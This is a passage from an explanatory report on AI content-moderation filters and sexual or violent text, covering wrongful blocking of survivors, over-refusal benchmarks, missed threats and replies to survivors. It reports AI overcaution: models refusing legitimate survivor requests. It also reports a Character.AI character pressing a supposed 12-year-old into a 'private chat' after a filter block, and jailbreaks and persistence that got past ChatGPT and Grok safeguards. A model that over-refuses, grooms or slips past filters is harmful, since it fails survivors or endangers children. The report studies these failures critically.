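Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024) studied television more systematically in *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails*. They asked ChatGPT to write scripts from summaries of real episodes, then ran those scripts and 81 real ones through OpenAI's moderation service. The service flagged about 18 per cent of the generated scripts and 69 per cent of the real ones. Penn Engineering's *Censoring Creativity* describes a case where a summary of a *Game of Thrones* episode produced a red policy warning instead of a script.

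Some of these flags were justified. Scripts for shows with more mature ratings were more likely to be flagged, so the flags partly tracked mature content, and a company may reasonably set stricter rules than a television channel. But a filter that flags two thirds of a sample of broadcast scripts is unsuitable for professional scriptwriting. The gap between real and generated scripts also suggests that ChatGPT wrote tamer television than people do, though real scripts may have been flagged more often simply because they were longer.

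One comedian interviewed for *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024) said that a model refused to write dark material because "it sort of thought I was going to commit suicide". Another pointed out that writers moderate themselves, since they can leave out any line they dislike.

In education, the problem may be how a model describes a book rather than whether it will discuss it. In *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, Yu, Knox and Wang (2026) asked six models 17 questions about each book in two groups. One group was about 200 books that people had tried to remove from American schools or libraries, including *Beloved* and *The Perks of Being a Wallflower*. The other was about 200 similar books with no recorded challenge. Only 30 of the 40,800 replies were refusals.

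The models added warnings to 44.6 per cent of replies about challenged books and 33.3 per cent of replies about other books. They also mentioned sexual content in 87.5 per cent of replies about challenged books, although Yu and colleagues estimate that only 60 to 70 per cent of those books contain any. A teacher who relied on such replies might reject a book for sexual content it doesn't contain.

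Figures from Yu and colleagues suggest that models bring up sex too often for both challenged and unchallenged books. The models mentioned sexual content in 44.5 per cent of replies about unchallenged books, although only about 5 per cent of those books contain it. Yu and colleagues conclude that models exaggerate the link between challenged books and sex, but the gap between the two groups was smaller in the replies (43 percentage points) than in the books (about 60). Their method may explain some of the excess mentions. They searched for keywords, which could count a reply saying that a book has no sexual content, and one of their questions asked directly about explicit scenes.

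There is much less evidence about sexual-health questions, although there are good reasons to expect mistakes. C4's word list included "sex", so the filter would have removed any page on contraception that used the word. In the 2026 audit, Qwen3Guard labelled a sentence about how people examine warts "controversial" and filed it under unethical acts. One of the students wanted to keep the sentence for people who have warts.

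Filters can also block health information for reasons unrelated to sex. Llama Guard 3 classifies specialised medical, legal or financial advice as unsafe. When Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran it on counselling transcripts in *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, this category accounted for about 90 per cent of its flags. A service that used it when answering teenagers' questions about contraception could therefore block good answers as medical advice, even if it filtered sexual content perfectly.

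### Testimony, court records and news about rape

Few studies appear to have tested filters directly on survivors' testimony, court records or news reports about rape. The closest is probably the study by Kim and colleagues, which used 258 transcripts of conversations between human counsellors and clients. Like survivors giving testimony, the clients describe painful experiences in the first person. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 2 per cent of the material, Google's ShieldGemma flagged 1 per cent and Llama Guard 3 flagged 28 per cent.

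The first two figures are fairly reassuring, since they suggest that these services don't block most conversations about distress. But the services also missed most of the harmful or dismissive counsellor replies that the researchers wanted them to catch. Recall was 9 per cent for OpenAI's service, 3 per cent for ShieldGemma and 34 per cent for Llama Guard 3, so the two low flag rates aren't evidence that those services understand counselling. Kim and colleagues give no separate result for conversations about sexual violence, where the vocabulary would be more likely to trigger a filter.

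The evidence that filters block news by mistake is little more than anecdotal. The GDELT Project's *ChatGPT Experiments* describes a content warning that appeared when researchers asked ChatGPT to summarise a Russian news broadcast. The example doesn't concern rape, and a single case can't show how often news triggers such warnings.

A proper test would use testimony, court judgments, news reports, novels and pornography that describe similar acts in similar words, and would report a separate false-positive rate for each kind of text that the filter should allow. It would also run the filter on both requests and replies.

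The base-rate problem is worse for a service that survivors use, because hardly anyone there asks for prohibited text. Suppose such a service receives 10,000 messages, 10 of which break the rules. Even with a false-positive rate of 2 per cent, filter A from the opening example would wrongly block about 200 messages to stop 9 or 10. If survivors' vocabulary raised the rate to 20 per cent, it would wrongly block about 2,000.

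### Over-refusal benchmarks

Researchers more often measure wrongful blocking with questions that only sound dangerous. XSTest contains 250 safe prompts with alarming words or subjects, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, along with unsafe prompts for comparison. OR-Bench contains about 80,000 prompts that seem harmful but aren't, which language models produced by rewriting harmful requests. Both can test whether a chatbot refuses safe prompts or a separate filter blocks them.

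*PGuard* tests its own filter, which reuses a chatbot's internal calculations, and nine others on both benchmarks. It also tests them on two collections of supposedly harmless traffic, Alpaca (mostly simple instructions) and WildChat (real conversations with a chatbot). The table shows a selection of the results. Each cell gives the percentage of acceptable prompts that the filter flagged, then the percentage of acceptable replies.

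| Filter | XSTest | OR-Bench | Alpaca | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, whole text, strict | 12.9 / 1.8 | 7.7 / 1.4 | 0.4 / 0.5 | 13.0 / 3.9 |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming, strict | 10.5 / 0.8 | 4.5 / 0.1 | 0.4 / 0.1 | 10.0 / 1.9 |
| WildGuard | 1.1 / 0.4 | 8.6 / 0.2 | 0.6 / 0.4 | 5.5 / 1.4 |
| PolyGuard | 3.8 / 21.8 | 8.7 / 1.0 | 0.6 / 1.2 | 15.0 / 10.4 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 7.7 / 0.7 | 0.3 / 1.3 | 0.2 / 0.2 | 10.3 / 4.2 |
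| PGuard with running averages, on Qwen3-8B | 10.1 / 2.4 | 2.2 / 6.5 | 0.2 / 0.2 | 7.4 / 4.4 |
| PGuard with running averages, on Qwen3.5-9B | 14.5 / 1.4 | 12.8 / 7.0 | 0.4 / 0.1 | 7.1 / 5.2 |

A filter's false-positive rate depends on the prompts used to test it. On Qwen3-8B, PGuard flagged 0.2 per cent of Alpaca's prompts, 7.4 per cent of WildChat's and 10.1 per cent of XSTest's. The ranking of filters also changes between datasets. WildGuard made the fewest mistakes on XSTest's prompts but more than most filters on OR-Bench's, so a developer who relied on results from one dataset could easily choose the wrong filter.

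WildChat is the most realistic of the four collections, but its figures are the hardest to interpret because real users do ask for prohibited things, and some of the blocks may have been correct. If all of them were mistakes, PGuard would wrongly block 4.4 per cent of replies, compared with filter A's 2 per cent. In the example of a million replies, with the same recall, PGuard would wrongly block about 44,000 and have a precision of about 10 per cent.

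None of these results is specific to sexual or violent text. XSTest's prompts are also short questions, which are very different from several paragraphs about an assault. A good score on XSTest shows that a filter can handle the word "kill" in a question about computers, but it is weak evidence that the filter can handle the word "rape" in a statement to the police.

### Reducing the mistakes

**Judging the reply as well as the request** has the best evidence. In the table, most of the separate guard models flagged far fewer acceptable replies than acceptable prompts. On XSTest, Qwen3Guard flagged 12.9 per cent of acceptable prompts but only 1.8 per cent of acceptable replies. However, PolyGuard flagged more acceptable replies than prompts on XSTest, as did PGuard on OR-Bench when it ran on Qwen3-8B.

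Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, explain why it often helps to consider the chatbot's likely reply. A filter that checks only the request has to block anything that might draw a harmful answer, even when the chatbot would have answered safely. Their filter uses the chatbot's internal numbers to predict whether its reply will be harmful. They tested it on two models that accept images as well as text, after adding a generated picture to each safe XSTest question. It wrongly blocked 58 per cent of the questions on one model and 63 per cent on the other, while the competing filters blocked between 71 and 100 per cent.

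That is an improvement, but nobody would want to use a service that blocked more than half of these harmless questions. On test questions from the same sources as its training data, Li and Zhan's filter wrongly blocked only 6 to 7 per cent. It had apparently learned those sources better than the general difference between harmful and harmless replies.

A second, slower check, like the one OpenAI uses for some subjects, also provides context. The PGuard team sent only flagged replies to a larger model that reasons about them before it gives a verdict. On Alpaca, this reduced the share of blocked replies from 0.215 to 0.056 per cent, and the larger model read only about one reply in 500. The only benefit is fewer wrongful blocks. However, Alpaca is easy material, and the team didn't test the second check on accounts of violence.

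**Separate settings for each category** can reduce mistakes by letting a service switch off a category that doesn't suit it. Kim and colleagues found that about nine in ten of Llama Guard 3's flags concerned specialised advice. A counselling service that switched off that category would reduce the share of material flagged from 28 per cent to roughly 3 per cent, but would then need another way to catch bad medical advice.

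Adjusting thresholds helps less when a filter puts acceptable and prohibited text in the same category, as it often does with survivors' statements and pornography. The developer can still set a separate threshold for each kind of user and count the wrongful blocks in each group.

Training on relevant examples is a more ambitious version of the same idea. Kim and colleagues trained a small model to recognise harmful counselling replies, and its recall was 51 per cent, higher than that of any of the three general systems. However, its balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of acceptable text it let through, was only 58 per cent. These figures imply that it also flagged about 35 per cent of acceptable replies, so its higher recall came partly from flagging more text overall.

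**Appeals** have obvious attractions, but there is little direct evidence for them in chatbots. They suit a banned account or a blocked manuscript better than a conversation, where a decision three days later is of little use. They also show a company only the mistakes that users report. If users appealed 2 per cent of filter A's 19,900 wrongful blocks, the company would hear about 398 and might assume that the problem was small. A survivor may not want a stranger to read what she wrote, and AI Dungeon's players objected to staff reading material that was much less personal.

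A better system would let users report a mistake without submitting the text, and would offer human review only to those who wanted it. The company could also check a random sample of blocked messages from users who agreed, so that its estimate of wrongful blocks didn't depend on who was willing to complain.

**Testing with affected groups** can reveal mistakes that an average hides, and some of them can be fixed. Perspective, whose developers had worked on identity bias for years, had the lowest worst-case ratio of the services that Proebsting and colleagues tested. OpenAI had trained its classifier on phrases that differed only in the identity they mentioned, which may explain why it wrongly flagged almost none of the similar phrases for most groups. It wrongly flagged more of the phrases about sexual orientation, which shows why developers have to check each group separately.

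Deciding which messages about sexual violence a filter should allow means asking survivors and the people who work with them, and paying them for their help. Two students can show that a filter's decisions look odd to a reader, but they can't say which details a survivor needs to include in a court statement or which harmless-sounding phrases her community uses for an assault.

### When children are involved

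Defenders of strict filters reply that preventing sexual text about children justifies false positives. Proebsting and colleagues are mostly concerned with wrongful blocking, but they accept that companies can have good reasons to be over-cautious, because generated text has harmed real people.

The argument is sound but incomplete. If letting one prohibited reply through is *k* times as bad as blocking one acceptable reply, blocking is the better choice whenever the chance that a reply is prohibited exceeds 1 / (1 + *k*). If *k* is 50, that threshold is about 2 per cent. Filter A wrongly blocks about four acceptable replies for each prohibited one it catches, so anyone who thinks a miss is more than about four times as bad as a wrongful block should prefer it to having no filter. Many people would consider a miss far worse than that for sexual text about a child.

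But a wrongful block is sometimes more than the small nuisance the calculation assumes. A fourteen-year-old who tells a chatbot that her stepfather is abusing her is also writing about sex and a minor. If the filter cuts her off, it may fail the child it is meant to protect. An adult who describes childhood abuse for a court may be cut off too. A low threshold is therefore easier to defend for a request to write a new sexual scene than for a message that reports abuse, even if both score highly in the same category.

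The harm from a mistaken flag also depends on what happens next. Stopping a reply about an eight-year-old laptop wastes a few seconds, but banning the user or reporting them to the police on the same evidence could do serious harm. A company can accept low precision when a flag leads only to a second check, but it should require much stronger evidence before it accuses anyone. A low threshold for sexual text about children also doesn't justify one for all sexual or violent text, where *k* is smaller and far more of the blocked text was written by adults for legitimate reasons.

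## Why does prohibited text still get through?

A filter that relies on vocabulary can miss a threat for the same reason that it can block a survivor's statement. Suppose a man writes to his former partner and mentions her new address, the time she gets home and how badly their last argument ended. He has threatened her without using any violent or sexual words. Her report to the police may contain a dozen, so the filter will probably give her report a higher score than his message.

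### Harmful meaning in harmless words

Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, tested whether models can look past the wording. They gave four models three rules and asked them to apply one at a time:

- **Appearance**: sensitive language is explicit, repeated, severe or dominant.
- **Intention**: the author wants, endorses or encourages harm, and isn't merely reporting or condemning it.
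- **Demonstration**: the text itself contains practical guidance or detail that someone could imitate.

The man's message breaks only the intention rule. The texts in the study came from online comments, posts on X, OpenAI's 2022 test set and messages to a chatbot. To label them, the researchers had GPT-4.1 score each text from 0 to 10 on six features, then applied fixed formulas to the scores. A text broke the intention rule if it scored above 3 for both harmful subject matter and the author's support, and if its support score was more than 2 points higher than its score for the author's distance from the subject.

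The table gives the percentage of rule-breaking texts that each model missed.

| Model | Appearance, online comments | Intention, online comments | Intention, posts on X | Intention, OpenAI's set | Intention, chatbot messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9 | 75 | 70 | 20 | 84 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 67 | 62 | 10 | 27 |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | 8 | 38 | 33 | 16 | 28 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 17 | 48 | 33 | 16 | 13 |

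Every model missed far more harmful intention than harmful language in the online comments. The models also misjudged appearance in 37 to 43 per cent of those comments, mostly because they flagged mild, joking or incidental words.

Qwen missed fewer comments with harmful intention than Gemini did, but it classified only 75 per cent of all the comments correctly, compared with Gemini's 92 per cent. Few of the comments broke the intention rule, so most of Qwen's errors must have been acceptable comments that it flagged.

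Some of the misses are debatable. Five people labelled 200 of the texts. They agreed with one another about intention only 71 per cent of the time, though their majority verdict matched the formula's label in 84 per cent of cases. The published examples of missed intention are mostly hostile generalisations about immigrants and other groups, which are quite different from a veiled threat of rape. Newer models may also do better.

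A harder test used texts that broke either the intention rule or the demonstration rule, but not both. The models got both verdicts right for only 6 to 53 per cent of these texts, depending on the model and the collection. Llama, for example, marked a question about how to kill someone and get away with it as a demonstration, although the question contained no instructions. This is a problem for policy-reading models, whose appeal is that a developer can write a rule such as "block endorsement of rape but allow accounts of it". Zhang and colleagues conclude that giving a model a rule is not enough to show that the model is using it.

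The researchers' formulas also handle survivors' accounts poorly. The formula for demonstration counts vivid detail about a harmful subject even without instructions, so it would probably mark a survivor's thorough police statement as unsafe.

The study also measured how well the models recognised the original categories in OpenAI's test set. Recall was between 20 and 49 per cent for sexual text involving minors, and between 17 and 42 per cent for graphic violence. But when the researchers merged all the prohibited categories into one, Gemini and GPT-5.2 caught at least 95 per cent of the prohibited text, so they had probably recognised most of it as unsafe and put it in the wrong category. Such errors still matter if a service has a stricter threshold for sexual text about children than for other sexual text.

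### Conversations that drift

Most filters check one message, or one message and its reply, so they can miss coercion, which often develops gradually. A compliment, a secret and a promise not to tell anyone are a familiar pattern of grooming between an adult and a child, though each is unremarkable on its own.

Some arithmetic shows how much a filter loses by judging each message separately. If each message is *L* times as likely to appear in a coercive conversation as in an ordinary one, then after *n* independent messages

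*odds of coercion = starting odds × Lⁿ*

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is coercive and *L* is 2. One such message raises the probability to only about 0.2 per cent, so a filter that acted on that message alone would be wrong nearly every time. Ten raise it to about 51 per cent and fifteen to 97 per cent. Evidence builds up more slowly in practice because real messages aren't independent, but a filter that assesses each message separately can't combine the evidence.

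The best-known example comes from Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. In *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, Brinsa describes a character that tried to move a supposed 12-year-old to a "private chat" after a filter removed one of its messages. Brinsa found the exchange in a filing from the company's 2026 bankruptcy, but it came from ParentsTogether Action's 2025 test, *Darling, Please Come Back Soon*.

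Adult researchers from that advocacy group, working with the Heat Initiative, created accounts for five invented children and spent about 50 hours talking to 50 characters. They stated the child's age within the first five minutes of each conversation. They counted 669 harmful replies, including 296 that involved grooming or sexual exploitation, all from characters presented as adults.

In the conversation Brinsa describes, the researcher played a 12-year-old on an account registered to a 13-year-old, and the character was a 21-year-old artist. The character dismissed the age difference and led the role-play towards sex. The filter then blocked one message. In its next messages, the character suggested the "private chat", explained how to open one and kept pressing, although the chat was already private. The report compares this to abusers moving children from a supervised app to a less supervised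 one.

The filter blocked a sexual message in two other published conversations. In one, a teacher character then agreed that a relationship would be possible if the girl changed schools. In the other, the character agreed to slow down but later brought the conversation back to sex.

A chatbot writes each reply from the character's description and the conversation so far. If a service removes one message but leaves everything that led up to it, the most likely continuation is more of the same scene, so the model can get round the filter without planning to.

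Drift doesn't explain every failure. If a filter knows that a user is 12, it should block a message in which an adult character tells her that age is unimportant, even without seeing the rest of the conversation. In another conversation, a "therapist" character asked a 13-year-old how old she was, but the service blocked her from typing the answer. This kept the most important information, her age, from the model. ParentsTogether Action doesn't say why the service blocked it.

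The 669 replies don't show what an ordinary child would have experienced, because the researchers sometimes raised sensitive subjects themselves and held the longer conversations only with the more responsive characters. But a few transcripts are enough to show that removing a message doesn't end a scene.

### Fiction, disguise and unfamiliar language

All of those conversations were role-play. Services want their models to write villains, so a model learns that a character may say things an assistant shouldn't. A filter that allows fiction must then distinguish it from requests presented as fiction, such as a threat against a real person written as dialogue. The text can be identical in both cases, and sometimes only the surrounding conversation reveals that the "character" has a former partner's name and address.

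Disguised wording can also get through because a classifier learns from particular spellings and phrases, and unusual ones may not resemble anything in its training examples. Tan and colleagues made random changes to capital letters, punctuation and spelling in Singlish texts, which mix English with Chinese, Malay and local slang. OpenAI's moderation service fell from an F1 of 64.0 to 52.2, while their own classifier, LionGuard 2, fell only from 87.1 to 85.6. Hurried or distressed people make errors like these, and someone who chose the changes deliberately could presumably lower the scores further.

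Filters can also miss ordinary wording in a language their training covered poorly. The table shows F1 scores on two Singaporean benchmarks, RabakBench and SGHateCheck.

| Filter | RabakBench, Singlish | RabakBench, Tamil | SGHateCheck, Singlish | SGHateCheck, Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 88.1 | 66.6 | 98.8 | 64.5 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 64.0 | 7.4 | 89.6 | 3.8 |
| Microsoft's Azure filter | 66.0 | 48.7 | 76.8 | 75.3 |
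| Google's Model Armor | 62.5 | 73.4 | 81.8 | 63.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60.6 | 73.0 | 68.8 | 58.8 |

OpenAI's service was almost useless in Tamil, but Model Armor and Llama Guard 4 did better in Tamil than in Singlish on the first benchmark. Developers therefore have to test each language rather than assume that a filter will be weakest in the one with the fewest speakers online. These scores cover all kinds of harmful text, not just sexual or violent text.

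Adding training data improves a filter only if the data resembles the text it will screen. The LionGuard 2 team's design reached an average F1 of 80.3 when trained only on Singaporean comments, but 45.3 when trained only on public English datasets. Adding machine translations into Malay and Tamil lowered its performance. The team suspected that the translation model had softened or mistranslated abusive text. A translated dataset of threats may lack the local expressions that a victim would recognise.

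### Models without safeguards

Someone who runs a downloaded model without a filter does not need to exploit these weaknesses. Li, Tang and colleagues found that further training can also undo much of the model's own safety training.

Developers can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, so a later and safer release protects only those who choose to install it. Strict filters on the large commercial chatbots may also push determined users towards downloaded models, where no one can see what they write. This limits how much any company's filter can reduce the total amount of prohibited text, but the filters are still worth keeping because the commercial services have far more casual and young users.

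### Do the defences work?

**Checking the output as well as the input** is the most useful protection against disguised requests. Even when a request is oddly worded, the reply is often in plain language that a filter can recognise. If each filter missed 20 per cent of prohibited exchanges and their mistakes were unrelated, only 4 per cent would get past both. In practice the mistakes overlap, especially when the same classifier checks both input and output, and a veiled threat can pass both checks. Each extra check also wrongly blocks more acceptable exchanges, so two filters that each stop 2 per cent of them could together stop nearly 4 per cent.

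**Scoring the whole conversation** is the natural response to drift. In the Character.AI test, the filter would have assessed everything the adult character wrote after the child stated their age with that age in view. But a survivor who discusses an assault over fifteen messages may use alarming words in all of them, and if the filter treats each one as a sign of prohibited content, its confidence in the wrong result will keep rising. A conversation filter should therefore track how the participants behave, including who introduces sex, whether someone has said no, and whether one party asks for secrecy. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that current models would find some of this difficult. Long conversations also take more computation to check, and the service must keep and process more of what users tell it.

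**Redirecting the exchange** after a block means ending the role-play and having the model write as an ordinary assistant. This removes the scene that would otherwise produce the next prohibited message. Closing the conversation is simpler and sometimes right, but it would be a cruel response to a child who had just described real abuse. Either measure works only if the rest of the product doesn't draw the user back into the role-play. When the test accounts left a conversation on Character.AI, the service sent notifications and emails in the character's voice to bring them back.

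Character.AI eventually announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s from 24 November 2025, according to the Kentucky Attorney General's complaint against it. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that a coalition of states still considers this inadequate because the limit covers only users the company correctly identifies as minors, can be bypassed, and doesn't apply to a feature called Stories.

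**Account enforcement** is aimed at persistence, which defeats most filters eventually. If a filter blocks a share *b* of varied, independent attempts, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − *bⁿ*:

| Share blocked | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |

A user who tries once will nearly always fail, but one who spends an evening on it has a good chance of getting through, even against the 99 per cent filter. Real attempts may succeed sooner because the user can learn from each refusal. Brinsa reports that in an October 2026 test of ChatGPT accounts for teenagers, persistence raised the number of harmful answers about self-harm, drugs and eating disorders from 49 to 98 out of 120, although OpenAI paused one of the accounts.

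Pauses and bans reduce *n*, which can help as much as a better filter. In the table, cutting someone off after ten attempts instead of fifty lowers their chance of getting prohibited text past the 95 per cent filter from 92 to 40 per cent. Pauses and bans work less well if the person can open another account in a minute, and they punish the wrong people if the flags are mistaken.

A company could lower the threshold instead. Suppose this raised the share blocked from 95 to 99 per cent and the false-positive rate from 2 to 6 per cent. A service with a million mostly acceptable replies would wrongly block about 40,000 more of them, and the user with fifty attempts would still have about a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A survivor whose first message is wrongly blocked may also never send another, while someone who wants prohibited text will try again.

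**Regular retesting** is necessary because both users and models change. TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026) reported that the British firm Mindgard obtained sexual and violent images from ChatGPT in June 2026, and that OpenAI added safeguards, but Mindgard said small changes still got past them. The following month, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that the same approach worked on Grok. Developers therefore have reason to test for failures found in competitors' products as well as their own.

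A small filter is quicker to repair. Tan and colleagues can retrain LionGuard 2 in under two minutes on an ordinary processor. They had native speakers write 391 difficult cases to find its failures. But LionGuard 2 depends on an OpenAI model that converts text into numbers, and any update to that model could require retraining and new tests. Each round of tests should include acceptable text about the same subjects as the prohibited text. Otherwise a developer may fix a failure by blocking acceptable text too, and the test results will look like an improvement.

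## How should a model answer a survivor of sexual violence?

OpenAI's Model Spec leaves room for accounts of personal harm, but allowing a model to answer a survivor does not settle what it should write. Even when the survivor's message passes every filter, the reply can make things worse.

The most developed guidance comes from health and social services. In the 1990s, staff in American mental health and addiction services came to recognise that many of their clients had survived violence, and that routine procedures such as restraint or repeated questioning could make them relive it. In 2001, the psychologists Maxine Harris and Roger Fallot argued that services should assume any client might have such a history, without waiting for the client to mention it. This approach became known as trauma-informed practice, and in 2014 the US Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration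 (SAMHSA) set out six principles for it. SAMHSA wrote them for organisations, so the table shows only one way of applying them to a single reply.

| SAMHSA principle | What a reply can do | What it should avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Ask whether she is safe now, and mention that someone else may be able to read the chat | Telling her to confront or block him without discussing the risk |
| Trustworthiness and transparency | State that it comes from software and what the software can't do | Promising secrecy that the service can't guarantee |
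| Peer support | Mention survivors' groups as one option | Claiming to know how she feels |
| Collaboration and mutuality | Ask what she wants from the conversation | Questioning her as if she had to prove a case |
| Empowerment, voice and choice | Offer options and accept it if she wants none of them | Telling her that she must report it |
| Cultural, historical and gender issues | Use her own words for what happened | Assuming the survivor's sex, or that the police or family are safe to tell |

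None of this requires a model to treat trauma. A hospital receptionist can follow the same principles without being a therapist.

### Why the first response matters

Between 67 and 80 per cent of sexual assault victims tell someone, usually family or friends, according to research cited in *Will you be there for me?* Some want help with the police or medical care, while others only want to make sense of what happened. Victims find it helpful when people listen without judgement, offer practical help and leave the decisions to them.

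Bad reactions to a survivor's disclosure are more clearly linked to harm than good reactions are to recovery. *What Survivors of Sexual Violence Want When Disclosing Their Experiences* summarises earlier studies in which blaming survivors, or trying to dictate their decisions, was associated with greater psychological distress. Some studies found fewer symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) after supportive reactions, but others found no effect on distress. A developer therefore has better grounds for training a model not to blame survivors than for promising that a kind reply will help them heal.

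These are correlations. *Social reactions to disclosure and perceived social support* notes that PTSD symptoms and perceived support seem to affect each other over time, so severe distress may also make a survivor feel less supported. The research also covers only reactions from people. Blame from a chatbot might hurt less because the survivor has no relationship with it, or more because she thinks it is impartial.

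A private chat with a chatbot has no audience, so it avoids one danger of posting online, which is losing control of the story. *“Reclaiming the Narrative” of Sexual Violence Disclosures on Social Media* reports interviews with 12 survivors. All had received some support after posting, but losing control of the story was also a main theme. A chatbot may still keep a record that an abuser can find.

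### Two replies to the same message

Suppose a woman writes: "A friend had sex with me on Saturday after I said no. I froze. I keep wondering if it was my fault."

A poor reply might read:

> I'm heartbroken to hear this, and I'll always be here for you. I can't discuss sexual content, but it would help to know exactly what happened. Had you been drinking? Did you make it clear that you wanted him to stop? You need to report this to the police so that he can't do it to anyone else. Please call a sexual assault hotline.

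A better one might read:

> I'm sorry that happened. You said no, and he is responsible for what he did. Many people freeze when they're frightened, and freezing doesn't mean you agreed. You don't have to tell me more or decide anything now. If you're hurt or in danger, I'd urge you to contact the emergency services. Some medical care works best in the first few days, and in many places you can get it without going to the police. Would you like to hear about that, find a person to talk to, or just talk here? I'm an AI, so I can't check that you're safe, and anyone who uses your device may be able to read this.

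Nobody has tested this exact wording on survivors, and a shorter version might suit someone in shock. But there are reasons for each difference.

Asking about drinking implies that her behaviour caused the assault, and asking whether she made it clear ignores what she has just written. The better reply answers her worry about fault directly. *Same violence, different answer* (Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) points out that the World Health Organization's clinical handbook tells health workers to do the same. Under the handbook, the woman's wishes also decide what care she gets.

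A poor reply asks for details without a purpose, and a chatbot can be designed to do this. *#MeTooMaastricht* (Bauer, Devrim and colleagues, 2019) describes an early prototype for survivors of sexual harassment in the Dutch city of Maastricht, trained on about 12,000 reports of harassment from India. The chatbot sorted each message into physical, verbal or non-verbal abuse and looked for a place, a date and a time. It asked for each missing detail up to three times, so a survivor who gave none of them could face nine requests before she received any contacts. It then asked whether she had told the police. The chatbot was partly meant to collect data on unreported harassment, which explains the questions but doesn't make them helpful to her. The team tested the conversation only on three scripts they had written themselves.

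A model can reasonably ask detailed questions when a survivor has requested a document that needs the answers. Falduti and Radu (2025), in *An AI-Based Approach to Early Reporting and Justice Initiation*, built a tool that drafts reports of intimate images shared without consent. It asks short questions one at a time about where and when the abuse happened, and leaves blanks for personal details so that the survivor never has to give them to the tool. Three legal experts thought it collected enough information to begin a case, but no survivors took part.

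Telling a survivor to report so that the perpetrator can't hurt anyone else makes her responsible for his future behaviour. But the model shouldn't stay silent about her options, because she may want to know about the police and needs to know early about medical care that has a time limit. A better reply mentions the care and lets her choose what to do.

A hotline number is useful, but on its own it can seem like a way to end the conversation. *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs* (2025) tested several chatbots with messages that included one from a woman who had bruises after fights with her husband. Across the whole test, ChatGPT expressed empathy or concern in every reply, but Llama did so in only about a third. Llama referred the woman with bruises to a domestic violence hotline. *From needs assessment to usability testing* reports that people interviewed during the design of AinoAid,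 a domestic violence chatbot, wanted to know what each service does and how long each step takes. Some also warned that not all professionals treat survivors well. A model could explain who will answer the hotline and what they are likely to ask.

### Chayn and the problem of false intimacy

A chatbot can't keep a promise like "I'll always be here for you", however kind it sounds. Distressed users can also mistake a chatbot for a person. Chayn, a charity that supports survivors of gender-based violence, launched a chatbot called Little Window in 2017 to answer questions and direct people to pages on its website. The charity later read the chat logs and found that many distressed users thought they were talking to a person, despite notices that Little Window was not human. Chayn took it offline in April 2020.

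*Resisting Humanization* (Rossi, Huyskes and Jorgensen, 2026) describes how Chayn went on to explore language models with researchers and practitioners in 2024 and 2025, a project that turned into a framework for building them responsibly. In 2025 the charity released Survivor AI, which helps people write requests to online platforms to remove intimate images shared without consent. It takes the user through a series of steps, rather than working as a chatbot, and shows which steps use a language model.

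Chayn limits human-like design because a survivor may come to depend on a friendly chatbot, trust its advice too much, or feel safer than she is. Many survivors have also faced impersonation or control through technology. The charity still wants its tools to feel warm, so it uses calming colours and lets people move at their own pace, but it doesn't try to keep them engaged for longer.

The confusion over Little Window is good evidence that a disclaimer may not be enough. There is no comparable evidence yet that Survivor AI's design serves survivors better, since Rossi and colleagues report no results from its users, and one of them had worked with Chayn on the framework. The two tools also do different jobs. A form suits a removal request but would be a strange reply to the woman who wonders whether Saturday was her fault. A model answering her should keep the warmth in sentences about her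 and leave out claims about its own feelings.

### How a refusal sounds

When a model wrongly refuses a survivor, the wording affects what she takes the refusal to mean. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (August 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues present a taxonomy of refusals based on research into how people refuse one another. Its three layers are whether the model did what the user asked, what reason it gave if it didn't, and how it phrased the refusal. They sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and used GPT-5.5 to label the 3,200 responses, after checking its labels against human ones on 100 examples.

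The models refused in 77 per cent of cases. The table shows their reasons, with invented examples of how each would sound to a survivor who wanted help with her police statement.

| Reason given | Share of refusals | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 70% | "I can't write about sexual assault, because that content is harmful." |
| None | 23% | "I can't help with that." |
| Company policy | 6% | "My guidelines don't allow me to write this." |
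| Lack of ability | 1% | "I'm an AI and can't prepare police statements." |

The most common reason models give for refusing is probably the worst one for a survivor, because it describes her own account as harmful. Citing policy is no more useful, but it at least attributes the limit to the company. A refusal with no explanation leaves her to guess the reason.

Nine in ten refusals stated outright that the model wouldn't do the task, and none hedged. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90 per cent of refusals, compared with 0 to 4 per cent for those from early 2026. But 55 per cent of all refusals offered to help with something else, and 39 per cent gave some other help.

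Expressions of concern can also misjudge the user. About 23 per cent of refusals about sex crimes contained some empathy or solidarity, but some of it treated the user as a danger to others. After refusing a request for child abuse material, one model offered a helpline for people attracted to children. That was a reasonable response to that request, but it would be an appalling one to someone describing her own childhood abuse.

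All of the prompts were harmful requests, so the percentages don't show how often models refuse survivors or how they word those refusals. Li and colleagues also didn't test how readers reacted. But the results show what models tend to write once they have classified a request as harmful, and a survivor may get a similar reply if a model misclassifies her message. If the model can't do part of what she asks, it could write: "This service won't let me write that section. You haven't done anything wrong by asking, and I can help you put your notes in order."

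### What happened when researchers tested chatbots

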